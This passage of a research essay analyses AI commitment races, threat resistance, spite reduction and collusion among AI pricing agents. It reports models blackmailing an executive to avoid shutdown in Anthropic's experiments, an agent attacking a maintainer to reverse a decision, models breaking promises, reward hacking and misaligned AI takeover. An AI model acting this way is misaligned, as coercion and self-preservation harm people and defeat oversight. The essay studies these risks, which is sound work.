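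More generally, if war gives each AI a payoff of −D, the average joint loss is 200 ÷ (50 + D). The AIs lose less on average when war is worse, because they become cautious faster than the damage grows. If real AI systems behaved like this, there would be little need to prevent catastrophic commitment races.

But the AIs are cautious only about losses they count themselves. Suppose war leaves each AI with 0, as in the table, but also does 200 units of harm to people neither AI cares about. The AIs still fight 4 per cent of the time, so the average loss is now 0.04 × (100 + 200) = 12. An observer who gives that harm no weight puts the loss at 4. If the harm is suffering, a suffering-focused view can therefore multiply the importance of preventing the race, even though the AIs are no more careful.

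### AIs that guess wrong about each other

The equilibrium also requires each AI to expect the right behaviour from the other, and two AIs that have never met may not. Suppose war gives each a payoff of −100, as before, and both think there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will commit. Each then expects 52 from committing (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100) and 49.5 from waiting, so both commit and war is certain. If both put the chance at 7 per cent, waiting looks better by 0.5, so both wait and peace is certain. A two-percentage-point difference in their beliefs therefore decides the outcome, even though neither AI miscalculates.

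For this reason, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) doesn't assume that AIs have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or reach an equilibrium in some other way. DiGiovanni considers avoiding this assumption one of the most important starting points for a good theory of AI bargaining.

In his model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each commit to a bargaining program, and T is the time when both first know which program the other has committed to. Alice's program might have her demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it might have her insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. After T, the programs bargain, and the AIs either split the resource or find that their demands are incompatible.

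Before T, each AI has three kinds of move. It can commit to a program, or to a partial restriction such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Or it can prepare, for instance by thinking more or developing better ways to commit. The AIs need not move at the same time, and their abilities can change over time.

A commitment can influence a rival only once the rival has verified it. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and each discovers too late that the other has done the same. Suppose each AI picks a random moment in a 100-hour period and commits then, unless it has already verified a commitment by the other. If verification takes one hour, both lock in their demands about 2 per cent of the time. If it takes ten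 hours, they do so 19 per cent of the time. But racing AIs wouldn't choose at random, because each has a reason to commit as early as possible. If both commit at the start, neither can verify the other's commitment in time, even if verification is quick.

An AI can protect itself from pressure by closing the channel through which it would learn of a rival's commitments. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob may be tempted to commit to a high demand first, but only if he expects her to learn of it and adapt. By closing her channel until she is ready, she tries to show him that committing early would gain him nothing. The danger is that Bob does the same. In the example with 100 units, an AI that can't see its rival's commitment can't respond by accepting 40 to avoid a war.

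The revised text of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that an AI's program might take into account whether the other AI verified that program before locking in its own. The program could then treat a rival that knowingly made an incompatible demand more harshly than one that did so unknowingly.

The model omits private information, reputations among larger groups, and the choices of the AIs' developers. It shows how a race could end in war between capable AIs, but not how likely this is.

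### What might prevent a race

One remedy is to make commitments conditional. Each AI could commit to demanding 60 but back down if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that an AI might reject this because a rival that knows the AI will back down can exploit it by demanding a lot.

Suppose that in the 100-unit example, two AIs with revocable demands split the resource equally. If only one AI's demand is irrevocable, that AI gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both demands are irrevocable, the AIs go to war. These are the same payoffs as in the original table, with "revocable demand" in place of "wait", so the AIs face the same race.

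The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a hierarchy of fallbacks instead. If two AIs' commitments are incompatible, they try a second bargaining process, and if that fails, a third. SPIs are one kind of fallback.

Commitments that need everyone's consent before they take effect would also avoid the problem, because nobody can use them to commit before the others. Dafoe and colleagues note that a set of conditional promises, each made by one party alone, can achieve the same result, but they think such promises are usually much harder to construct, probably because each party has to commit to more complex behaviour.

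In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can secure cooperation by each submitting a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this approach to parties with secrets. In one example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable. The country can instead reveal its secrets only to a counterpart that has committed to an agreed settlement.

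Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each party gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes include ones with no waste, but in a dispute over 100 units they also include many ways to divide the total. The parties could still commit to different divisions, and devices that recognise only exact copies would then punish each other.

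Another proposal is to delay binding commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk would like to see an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an intent-aligned AI. It hopes to give early systems good enough starting points that they don't lock in a catastrophic policy before they can think it through. Preventing such lock-in is one of the two directions that Clifton and colleagues tentatively consider most promising for technical work on AGI conflict.

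An AI that waits will get the smaller share if its rival commits. This loss is fairly small in the 100-unit example, where an AI that always waits gets at least 40 and never ends up in a war. But if the rival can demand 95, waiting may leave only 5, and the AI's developers would be under much more pressure to let it commit.

Better verification would shorten the delay in which two AIs can lock in conflicting demands. Such verification is already possible for very simple agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of how each pair of programs in a library of eight interacts when both can read the other's code. People wrote some of these proofs, and an AI agent wrote others. Proving similar facts about a large neural network would be far harder.

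Verification can also do harm by making threats more credible, and so more tempting. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, which gives states and companies a reason to hand decisions to AI agents. For example, a human veto would protect against a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system but would also weaken the threat to retaliate.

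Stopping AIs from making commitments altogether would also be unwise, because parties that can't trust each other to keep a settlement may fight. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that states in that position also spend heavily on arms and on monitoring one another. Research that speeds up verification and makes treaties easier to enforce is therefore safer than research that only makes it easier for one party to bind itself.

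Decision theory might offer a more fundamental solution by finding a way of making choices that doesn't reward whoever commits first. One candidate is updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned about its situation, so it needn't give in when it discovers a rival's commitment. But Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent therefore has a reason to do it as soon as possible, perhaps before thinking carefully about which policy to adopt. One decision theorist who has worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 reports little progress and is unsure that a good solution exists, so it would be unwise to rely on decision theory alone.

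### Would superintelligent systems solve the problem easily?

The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that AIs are under no real time pressure to commit. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The essay is mostly about AIs in different parts of the universe that learn about one another only by simulation. Such an AI can refuse to simulate its rival until it has chosen its own commitment, so it doesn't need to hurry. Its only deadline is the point where its decision process has used too much computing power for others to simulate.

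Since both AIs may do this, their demands might still overlap, and the essay proposes penalties that grow with the overlap. Suppose two AIs each demand 51 per cent of a pie, leaving 49 for the other. Each starts with half. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Each final share x therefore satisfies x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), which gives 47. Together the AIs lose 6 per cent of the pie and avoid a war. If both demand 60, they end up with 20 each, and if both demand two-thirds, nothing is left. The proposal therefore relies on superintelligent AIs making similar guesses about what is fair.

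Milder penalties for clashing commitments can also encourage racing. In the 100-unit example, suppose that two AIs that both commit get 20 each instead of 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each AI then commits a third of the time, their demands clash 11 per cent of the time, and the average joint loss rises from 4 to about 6.7 units. If both AIs would commit anyway, the milder penalties reduce the joint loss by 40 units. Milder penalties therefore help when AIs misjudge each other, but can do harm when AIs judge each other well and race more because clashes are less damaging.

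In an update soon afterwards, the essayist lowered the estimated chance that the solution works to 75 per cent, because an AI might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to come under the rival's influence. A second update three days later described a potentially fatal flaw. An AI might decide to resist all threats except those from rivals that bound themselves before they could have known about this exception. Giving in to such rivals avoids a fight and can't have encouraged them to make their threats. But if AIs reason like this, a rival that blindly binds itself to an extreme demand wins after all.

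One commenter replied that refusing an unfair demand still punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if the agent that remains can no longer change its mind. If unfair agents regularly used such commitments to shield themselves, others would learn to suspect everyone who had made one. The essayist found this plausible but became less certain that races end fairly.

A related view is that only foolish agents race to commit, because a sensible agent refuses unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Critics answer that a rival may have committed before it knew whom it would face, so a threat that is irrational against an agent known to resist may have looked worthwhile when the rival made it. The rival may also have its own rule against giving in to what it considers unfair.

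Kokotajlo expects advanced AIs to handle commitment races at least as well as human societies, which squabble and sometimes fight but mostly establish norms and governments. He still thinks the risk is unacceptably high. Others doubt that AIs that learn from people, or defer to them, will handle these races better than people do. The case for optimism is fairly strong for mature superintelligent systems that have time to think, but much weaker for the first systems powerful enough to make dangerous commitments. Those early systems might bind their wiser successors before anyone has worked out how to bargain well.

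### Does any present system show the problem?

Experiments on current language models have found some of the conditions for a commitment race. Models can write programs that respond to other programs, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they develop ways of reading an opponent's code and adapting to it. But a model's promise alone does not bind it, since *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models readily break public promises when they gain by doing so.

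Outside enforcement can make agreements between AI systems binding. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two models have to pay coloured chips to cross a board. Before they move, they negotiate which tiles each will pay for on the other's behalf. A third model writes down the agreed terms, and the game enforces them automatically. Both players have to agree, so neither can use such a contract to bind itself first to the other's disadvantage.

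*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests how models handle conflicting demands. In one game, two players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. Another is Chicken, with ordinary and higher penalties for crashing. The paper reports that models from different companies increasingly compete alike but cooperate differently. If this carries over to future systems, AIs from different developers may well disagree about what is fair. But the players in these games move at a set time and can't gain by committing early.

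*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of games based on AI safety risks, has a version in which the model is told that its counterpart has signed a binding contract, with independent monitoring and heavy penalties. The model only has to respond to this commitment.

Current systems therefore show many of the abilities involved, but these experiments don't show AIs racing to bind themselves. A more direct test would let two models lock in a successor's demands at any time, and vary how long each waited to learn what the other had done. If models committed earlier when verification was slow, and fought more often as a result, Kokotajlo's argument would have some experimental support. The Center on Long-Term Risk's planned tests for hasty commitments would also be useful because they would show whether models recommend such commitments, but they don't require a rival.

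### Races on Earth and races with distant rivals

The near-term case for this work is modest. Two companies' AI negotiators might commit to incompatible terms and miss out on a good deal, but their owners can usually renegotiate, and courts can settle disputes. A company can prevent much of the harm with little effort by requiring human approval for commitments that would be hard to undo. The near-term case is much stronger if a clash between states could kill large numbers of people in the next few years, but most of the work needed would then be the same as for preventing extinction.

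The extinction-focused case for preventing commitment races rests on those between AI projects or states on Earth. For example, one state might announce that its AI will automatically attack any rival data centre above a certain size, while its rival commits to building a larger one and retaliating automatically against any attack. Each side wants its commitment to make the other back down, but both commitments could be in place before either side has verified the other's. Anyone who wants humanity to survive has reason to prevent this, however much weight they give to suffering.

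Governments and their citizens have much to lose in such a war, which should make them cautious. But the 100-unit example shows that caution fails if both sides are slightly too confident that the other won't commit. The most useful work would therefore be fairly practical, such as faster verification, agreements that both sides must approve, and delays that let people cancel a commitment before it takes effect. Some of this overlaps with ordinary arms control. Conflict researchers can add most where AI creates new ways to commit, such as binding a successor system.

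An AI that controls Earth's future might also enter commitment races with distant agents. It might one day meet another civilisation, or it might engage in acausal bargaining, in which agents that can never communicate respond to predictions of what the others would do. Preventing human extinction gives almost no reason to work on these distant races, since humanity has already survived in most of the relevant scenarios. The exception is a hostile civilisation that could reach Earth and destroy it.

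Upside-focused people have more reason to care. Kokotajlo worries that an AI with good values could end up in fights with other value systems across the multiverse, and that we would then wish we had built a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Nobody would threaten people to put pressure on a paperclip maximizer. But it would be the better choice only if the harm from the fights outweighed all the good that the AI with good values achieved. This is easier to believe if suffering gets extra weight, though an upside-focused person could agree if the fights were destructive enough.

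The argument also depends on several uncertain assumptions: distant agents exist, they can predict what our AI would do, they have some reason to carry out their threats, and present research affects how our AI responds. Even if all of these are true, wiser AI systems can probably do most of the thinking later, provided early systems don't lock in a policy first. Someone with upside-focused values should therefore fund precautions against early lock-in before funding a general theory of acausal bargaining.

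If a misaligned AI has already taken over Earth, its commitment races with distant rivals matter mainly to people focused on reducing suffering. Without that focus, work on distant races becomes a much lower priority, but human survival is still reason enough to prevent races between states and AI projects on Earth.

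## Should AI agents be built to resist threats, whatever one's values?

Developers have to decide how an AI agent should respond to excessive demands, whether or not it rushes to bind itself so that nobody can profit from threatening it later. Hardly anyone wants an agent that is easy to extort, but people may disagree about building one to resist, because some threateners will carry out their threats anyway, and moral views differ a lot on how bad that is.

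### Refusing, and convincing others that you will

The simplest policy is never to give in to threats. The hard part is convincing threateners of this in time. Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a target has to show its obstinacy before the threatener commits itself. If the threatener doesn't believe the target and commits itself anyway, both sides lose.

A target can also give up its own power to concede. In one of Schelling's examples, a police officer writes a car's registration number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, who then can't threaten the officer into dropping the matter. Many universities similarly protect teachers by denying them the power to change a recorded grade. A company could likewise give its AI purchasing agent no authority to pay ransoms, though a threatener might then target whoever has that authority.

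Reputation has a similar effect. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more believably than a private citizen, because it has later cases to think about. An AI model that negotiates for thousands of customers is in the insurer's position, since one concession could invite demands on all of them. But outsiders have to see how each dispute ends, so confidential settlements would weaken the effect. Threateners also have reputations, and may carry out a threat at a loss to make their next threat more believable.

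### Accepting an unfair offer most of the time

Flat refusal works badly when two parties honestly disagree about what is fair. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide 10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. If the responder rejects everything below the 5 it considers fair, both get nothing when the proposer thinks 4.99 is fair and offers that. But if the responder accepts everything, a proposer who can predict this will offer 1.

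In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky suggests accepting unfair offers with a probability that makes them slightly unprofitable for the proposer. If the proposer demands more than 5 for itself, the responder accepts with probability (5 ÷ d)^1.01, where d is the demand. For a demand of 6, this is just under 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than the 5 it could have had for certain.

| Proposer's demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
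|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would earn 5 on average from any demand of 5 or more, so it would have no reason to choose the fair one. The extra 0.01 makes demands above 5 earn slightly less on average, which gives the proposer a reason to choose the fair demand.

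The rule wastes value even when nobody is trying to cheat. If the proposer thinks that 6 is fair and insists on it, about one deal in six fails, so the pair loses an average of 1.7 units over a disagreement about one unit. Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste while giving the parties no reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had derived the rule from more basic principles.

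Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, describes an earlier version of the idea that doesn't use chance. In his example, you and a counterpart get 8 each if you fail to cooperate. You think 12 each is fair, but your counterpart thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11. Accepting that split would reward it for having a convenient idea of fairness. You can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for your counterpart, because it would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. Together you lose 3 of the 24 units, whereas failing to cooperate would lose 8.

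A commenter found a compromise with a smaller loss, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. You would get 11 and your counterpart 12, a loss of only 1. But then each agent's idea of fairness affects only the other's share, so an agent with the slightest ill will could shrink your share without reducing its own. Under Yudkowsky's version, it would lose some of its own share by doing so.

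People are much harsher than either version. In one set of results Yudkowsky reports, responders accepted 79 per cent of $4 offers out of $10, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers, so offering $1 earned the proposer only $1.80 on average. Yudkowsky thinks this severity may make sense where some people are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept $3 offers 70 per cent of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, and pushovers accept them 90 per cent of the time, which earns $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is a pushover, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than by offering $5. An AI agent dealing with strangers might therefore have to refuse more often than the formula implies, and a larger number of honest deals would fail.

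### Hard bargains that look like threats

The right amount of resistance also depends on what would have happened without the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice has a button that would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money and cost her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Alice is entitled to nothing, so Bob has to make her expected gain negative, which means giving in less than one time in three. At exactly one in three she would break even, since a third of $1,000 equals two-thirds of $500. If she had instead made a greedy offer in an otherwise useful trade, he could have accepted five times in six.

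Bob therefore needs to tell threats from hard bargains. If he mistakes hard bargains for threats, he will wreck many good deals, and the opposite mistake will attract more threats.

Separating threats from honest warnings about what someone would do anyway isn't enough, because some threats are what many people would consider ordinary bargaining. Schelling's examples of threats include calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Union leaders may also stir up their members to expect $2 so that the leaders can't accept $1.60 even if they want to. An extortionist who makes himself unable to back down is using the same technique.

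Schelling describes two countries bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars. If one threatens a purely punitive tariff on something else, the threat won't work if the other country's negotiators have no authority to discuss anything but cheese and cars. A narrow mandate could protect an AI negotiator in the same way, though it would also rule out useful trades across topics.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture from 1959, treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Since punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, the threatener has to make the threat believable, for example by binding itself irrevocably, staking something it would lose by backing down, or seeming irrational. These methods work equally well for a robber and for a country that wants to deter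 an invasion. Most people would want an AI agent to defy the robber but take the country's warning seriously, so the agent needs a view about who is entitled to what.

Yudkowsky's 2013 principle rules out giving in to blackmail, but it assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, so building an agent that resists threats is harder than choosing an acceptance rate. Baumann suggested that getting machine learning systems to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem for preventing the worst outcomes from AI. Building such a detector requires deciding what counts as a threat.

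### Making AIs less inclined to threaten

Developers can also try to make AIs that don't want to threaten anyone. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups.

A policy of resisting threats can fail against even a mildly spiteful threatener. In Clifton's threat game, the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 10 if the threat is carried out. If the threatener values each unit of the target's loss at 0.1, its net loss falls to 1, and the target must give in less than about 15 per cent of the time to deter it, compared with 29 per cent without spite. If the threatener values each unit at more than 0.2, it gains by doing the harm whatever the target does, so a reputation for firmness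 will not deter it.

Besides rewards for beating rivals, Macé and colleagues describe several ways training might produce spite. An agent that likes revenge frightens others into complying, so it may score well in games that reward toughness. An agent that learns from people may copy their vindictiveness, or their habit of seeing negotiations as more of a contest than they are. Training may also leave excessive punishments uncorrected. Two agents might cooperate in training because each would punish a betrayal forever, but since neither betrays the other, training never penalizes either for such an extreme policy.

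Some remedies would take little effort. Developers could replace purely competitive games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filter vindictive examples out of the training data. Testing whether the remedies work is harder, because a useful agent must sometimes punish bad behaviour, and testers have to tell that apart from spite. Others may also offer worse deals to an AI they consider mild. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how the AI was trained or may have already settled their own policies. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

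They also expect this work to matter most if alignment fails. In Forethought's list of project ideas, Lukas Finnveden argues that even if it is very hard to make an AI that reliably accepts correction from humans, it may be less hard to make one that isn't spiteful. Finnveden proposes studying how training data, prompts and training methods shape language models' personalities, and looking for traits that are easy to influence. If people lost control anyway, a less spiteful AI might treat them better, or get on better with other powerful agents whose values partly overlap with human values.

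This approach works only if a trait that developers can influence during training survives in an AI whose other goals they failed to control. Finnveden warns that further training on familiar situations may produce only a shallow change that won't carry over to a world where humans are no longer in charge. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that the approach will work either, but they think some of the measures take little enough effort to be worth trying.

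Later proposals apply similar reasoning to other traits. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests steering AIs towards a fairly harmless kind of reward-seeking if they learn to game their training. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends trying to make AIs cautious about risking resources. A risk-averse misaligned AI would prefer a deal with humans to a rebellion if it thought payment was more likely than victory. It should also be reluctant to make a threat that might fail. But the same caution would make it easier to extort, because it would give up more to avoid a bad outcome.

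### Blackmail by language models

The best-known evidence that AI systems might threaten people comes from experiments the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. In a simulated company, a model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and that the company will shut the model down at five o'clock. In one run quoted by VentureBeat, Claude wrote that it would keep the affair secret if the executive cancelled the shutdown and would send the details to his wife and the board if he didn't. Exposing the affair wouldn't have kept Claude running, so this is a threat in the strict sense.

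| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The models often acknowledged that their actions were wrong and went ahead anyway. Anthropic had built the scenario to make blackmail tempting, so the percentages don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers also tried a deliberately extreme version in which a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

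Those models are now old. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same test. This is some evidence that training can remove coercive habits. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on prompts very similar to the test can suppress the behaviour there without generalising well to other situations.

In a follow-up, Anthropic (2026) looked for other serious failures in models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and described four kinds. The follow-up also cites a case from outside the laboratory, in which an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular charting library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision.

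The stakes in that dispute were tiny, but the attack also cost very little. An agent that can publish an article for a few cents loses almost nothing when its target refuses to give in, so only a target that practically never gives in can deter it.

None of this evidence shows whether resistance works against AI systems. The executive in Anthropic's blackmail experiment has no known policy on blackmail, and the surrogate goal experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues had targets but no threatener. Researchers could easily combine the two by telling the model that the executive has never given in to blackmail and that everyone knows it. If the model stopped making threats, that would suggest it had been choosing them because it expected them to work. If it blackmailed him just as often, resistance would be a poor defence and developers would have to change the model.

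### When giving in looks better

Firm resistance protects resources, but it may lead to more threats being carried out than giving in would. A suffering-focused person fears that outcome most, so one might expect them to prefer a softer policy.

To test this, suppose that in Clifton's threat game, 5 per cent of potential threateners make a threat whatever the target's policy is, because they misjudge it or don't care. The rest threaten only if they expect to gain, which they do if the target gives in more than two-sevenths of the time. Anyone who makes a threat carries it out if the target refuses. In the last column, the harm from an executed threat counts as 200 instead of the original 10.

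| Target's policy | Executed threats per 100 encounters | Average loss, ordinary weight | Average loss, 20 times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives in half the time | 50 | 7.5 | 102.5 |
| Gives in a quarter of the time | 3.75 | 0.44 | 7.6 |
| Never gives in | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

At ordinary weight, never giving in is ten times better than always giving in. Always giving in becomes the best of the four policies at 20 times that weight, so a difference in values can reverse the advice on whether to build agents that resist threats.

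Flat refusal and complete surrender break even at a weight of 10, the top of the range MacAskill suggests for suffering. But the break-even weight depends just as much on how many threateners ignore the target's policy. If only 1 per cent do, it rises to 50, and if 20 per cent do, it falls to 2.5. Two people with the same values could reach opposite conclusions if one expects more reckless or spiteful threateners.

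At both weights, giving in half the time is worse than always or never giving in, because it attracts every threatener and then refuses half of them. Giving in a quarter of the time looks slightly better than never giving in, but it leaves little room for error. If carrying out a threat lowered the threatener's payoff by 1 instead of 2, a target would have to give in less than one time in six to deter it.

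The calculation also makes surrender look better than it is. It assumes that the number of encounters stays the same, but a target that always gives in would probably attract more extortionists. If it attracted twice as many, its losses would match those from flat refusal even at the higher weight. The extortionists could also use what they gained to threaten others who don't give in. And two threateners may make opposite demands, which the target can't both satisfy. Always giving in is therefore a risky way to prevent suffering, though a suffering-focused person has good reason to worry about flat refusal.

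AI agents would do better to combine refusing to give in to threats with deflecting them onto a harmless target. Baumann suggested setting up the deflection before an agent commits to refusing, so that if threateners punish it for the commitment, the punishment is already aimed at the harmless target. Reducing spite also helps because it lowers the number of threateners who can't be deterred, and it doesn't require settling how much weight to give suffering.

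### Who has reason to pay for this work

The near-term case for making AIs less coercive is strong. An AI agent has already tried to pressure a real person, and developers can test for such behaviour cheaply. They also have a commercial reason to do so, because few customers want an assistant that might blackmail them. What remains for conflict researchers is mostly to study disputes between AI agents, which ordinary tests of how a model treats its users may miss. The near-term case for building agents that resist threats is weaker. Limiting what agents are authorised to do and requiring human approval for large payments would prevent much of the harm without any theory of fairness, and an agent that mistakes a tough supplier for an extortionist will cost its owner money.

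On extinction-focused grounds, the advice can reverse too. If an AI could kill everyone and demanded a few data centres, refusing would be reckless unless humanity were very sure that the threat was a bluff or that giving in would lead to ruin later. But if it demanded permanent control over humanity, giving in would gain nothing, because on these grounds it would be as bad as extinction. Someone who wants humanity to survive should therefore favour stronger resistance to larger demands. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the corresponding choice for a state making demands, which can ask for more only by accepting a greater risk of war.

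Reducing spite in misaligned AIs helps humanity survive only while people can still defend themselves or make a deal. After that, the work matters mainly to people focused on reducing suffering.

Upside-focused people have reason to support both kinds of work. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought points out that someone who pays an extortionist to leave animals alone will probably still think the world is worse than if the extortionist had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so extortion could steadily drain their resources. A credible policy of resistance can prevent that loss, but a surrogate goal can't.

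How bad executed threats are depends on one's moral view. Suppose they take up 1 per cent of all resources and everything else goes perfectly. If good and bad weigh the same, the future is worth 98 out of 100. If bad weighs 100 times as much as good, the future is worth less than nothing. Forethought also considers views on which good and bad are added up separately and each total has a limit. A vast civilisation might reach both limits, and its future would then be worth nothing at best, however much good it contained.

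According to the essay, groups with different values probably wouldn't agree on a stable legal system that reliably prevented such threats. If that is right, some of the protection has to come from the AIs themselves. Research on threats is also risky because, as Forethought notes, merely learning about them can make people more likely to use them. That is a reason to start with training methods that reduce spite, since developers can publish these without teaching anyone how to extort.

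## Does preventing collusion among AI agents need any special moral premise?

AI agents that never threaten one another can still do harm by colluding, usually by making customers pay too much. Governments were punishing cartels, groups of firms that keep prices high together, long before AI, so near-term work on preventing collusion needs no special moral premise. It is less clear that the same work would help humanity survive, and someone with a suffering-focused view has some reason to rank it low.

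### What keeps a cartel together

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month when they compete. If both charge a high price, each earns 15. A seller who undercuts the other earns 22 that month, but from then on the other charges the competitive price and both go back to earning 10.

Each seller values next month's profit at 90 per cent of the same profit now. Keeping the price high earns a seller 15 a month, which is worth 15 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 150. Undercutting earns 22 now and 10 a month afterwards, which is worth 22 + 0.9 × 100 = 112. Both sellers therefore keep the price high without needing to discuss it.

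The arrangement works because both sellers gain from the high price, each would notice if the other undercut it, and each would respond by lowering its own price. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model these conditions. Write C for the monthly profit in the cartel, D for the profit from undercutting, N for the competitive profit, δ for the value of next month's money relative to this month's, and ρ for the chance that the partner notices. Their result amounts to saying that a member stays in the cartel if

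D − C ≤ ρ × δ/(1 − δ) × (C − N).

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss of future cartel profits. In the example, the gain is 7 and the loss is 45 if the partner always notices. Cheating becomes profitable when the partner notices less than about 16 per cent of the time. It is also profitable for sellers who care little about the future. A higher cartel price makes undercutting more tempting, so sustaining it requires more patience.

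### Ways to break a cartel

Fines reduce the gain from colluding. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) point out that a fine is enough to deter collusion if its size times the chance of paying it is at least the extra profit from colluding. The extra profit here is 5 a month, so a one-in-ten monthly chance of a fine of 50 would be enough. A somewhat smaller fine can also work, because it only has to make undercutting more attractive than continuing to collude.

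| Situation | Value of staying | Value of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 150 | 112 (undercut) |
| The partner notices undercutting one time in ten | 150 | 152.5 (undercut once) |
| One chance in ten each month of a fine of 40 | 110 | 112 (undercut) |
| Reward of 60 for reporting the partner | 150 | 160 (report, then compete) |

Under the table's assumptions, only sellers charging the high price risk a fine. The reward works even if outsiders would never have found the cartel themselves, provided they can check a report. It also gives each member a reason to worry that the other will report first.

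Competition authorities use all of these methods. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, a member of the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Authorities also change what firms know about one another, because openness can help sellers police a cartel, just as it can help rivals trust a treaty. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut its partners before they find out, whereas in an open auction they can respond at once. The Commission also made container shipping companies stop announcing intended price rises, since rivals could use the announcements to coordinate.

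New competitors can have a similar effect. Three French mobile operators had avoided selling cheap plans that would compete with their own expensive ones. When a fourth operator entered in 2012, each of the three launched a low-cost brand.

Idowu and colleagues suggest equivalent sanctions for AI agents, such as lowering an agent's reward, cutting off its communication channels or memory, or excluding it from a market. They describe an experiment in which Chica and colleagues penalised simple learning agents for charging more than the market average. Collusion almost disappeared as the penalty grew.

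Punishing AI agents for collusion raises its own problems. A developer can slightly change a banned agent and release it under a new name. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent, or which part of its training, produced the collusion. They also have to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation, and overly harsh penalties could discourage both.

### High prices without a cartel

The early experiments used Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that such agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. In 2024, Fish and colleagues reported similar results for GPT-4 (recounted in Garra, 2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*). Fish's team ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two prompts, neither of which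 mentioned collusion. Agents charged more when told not to undermine profitability than when reminded that lower prices increase sales. The researchers also rewound some markets and added worries about a price war to an agent's notes, which led it to charge more.

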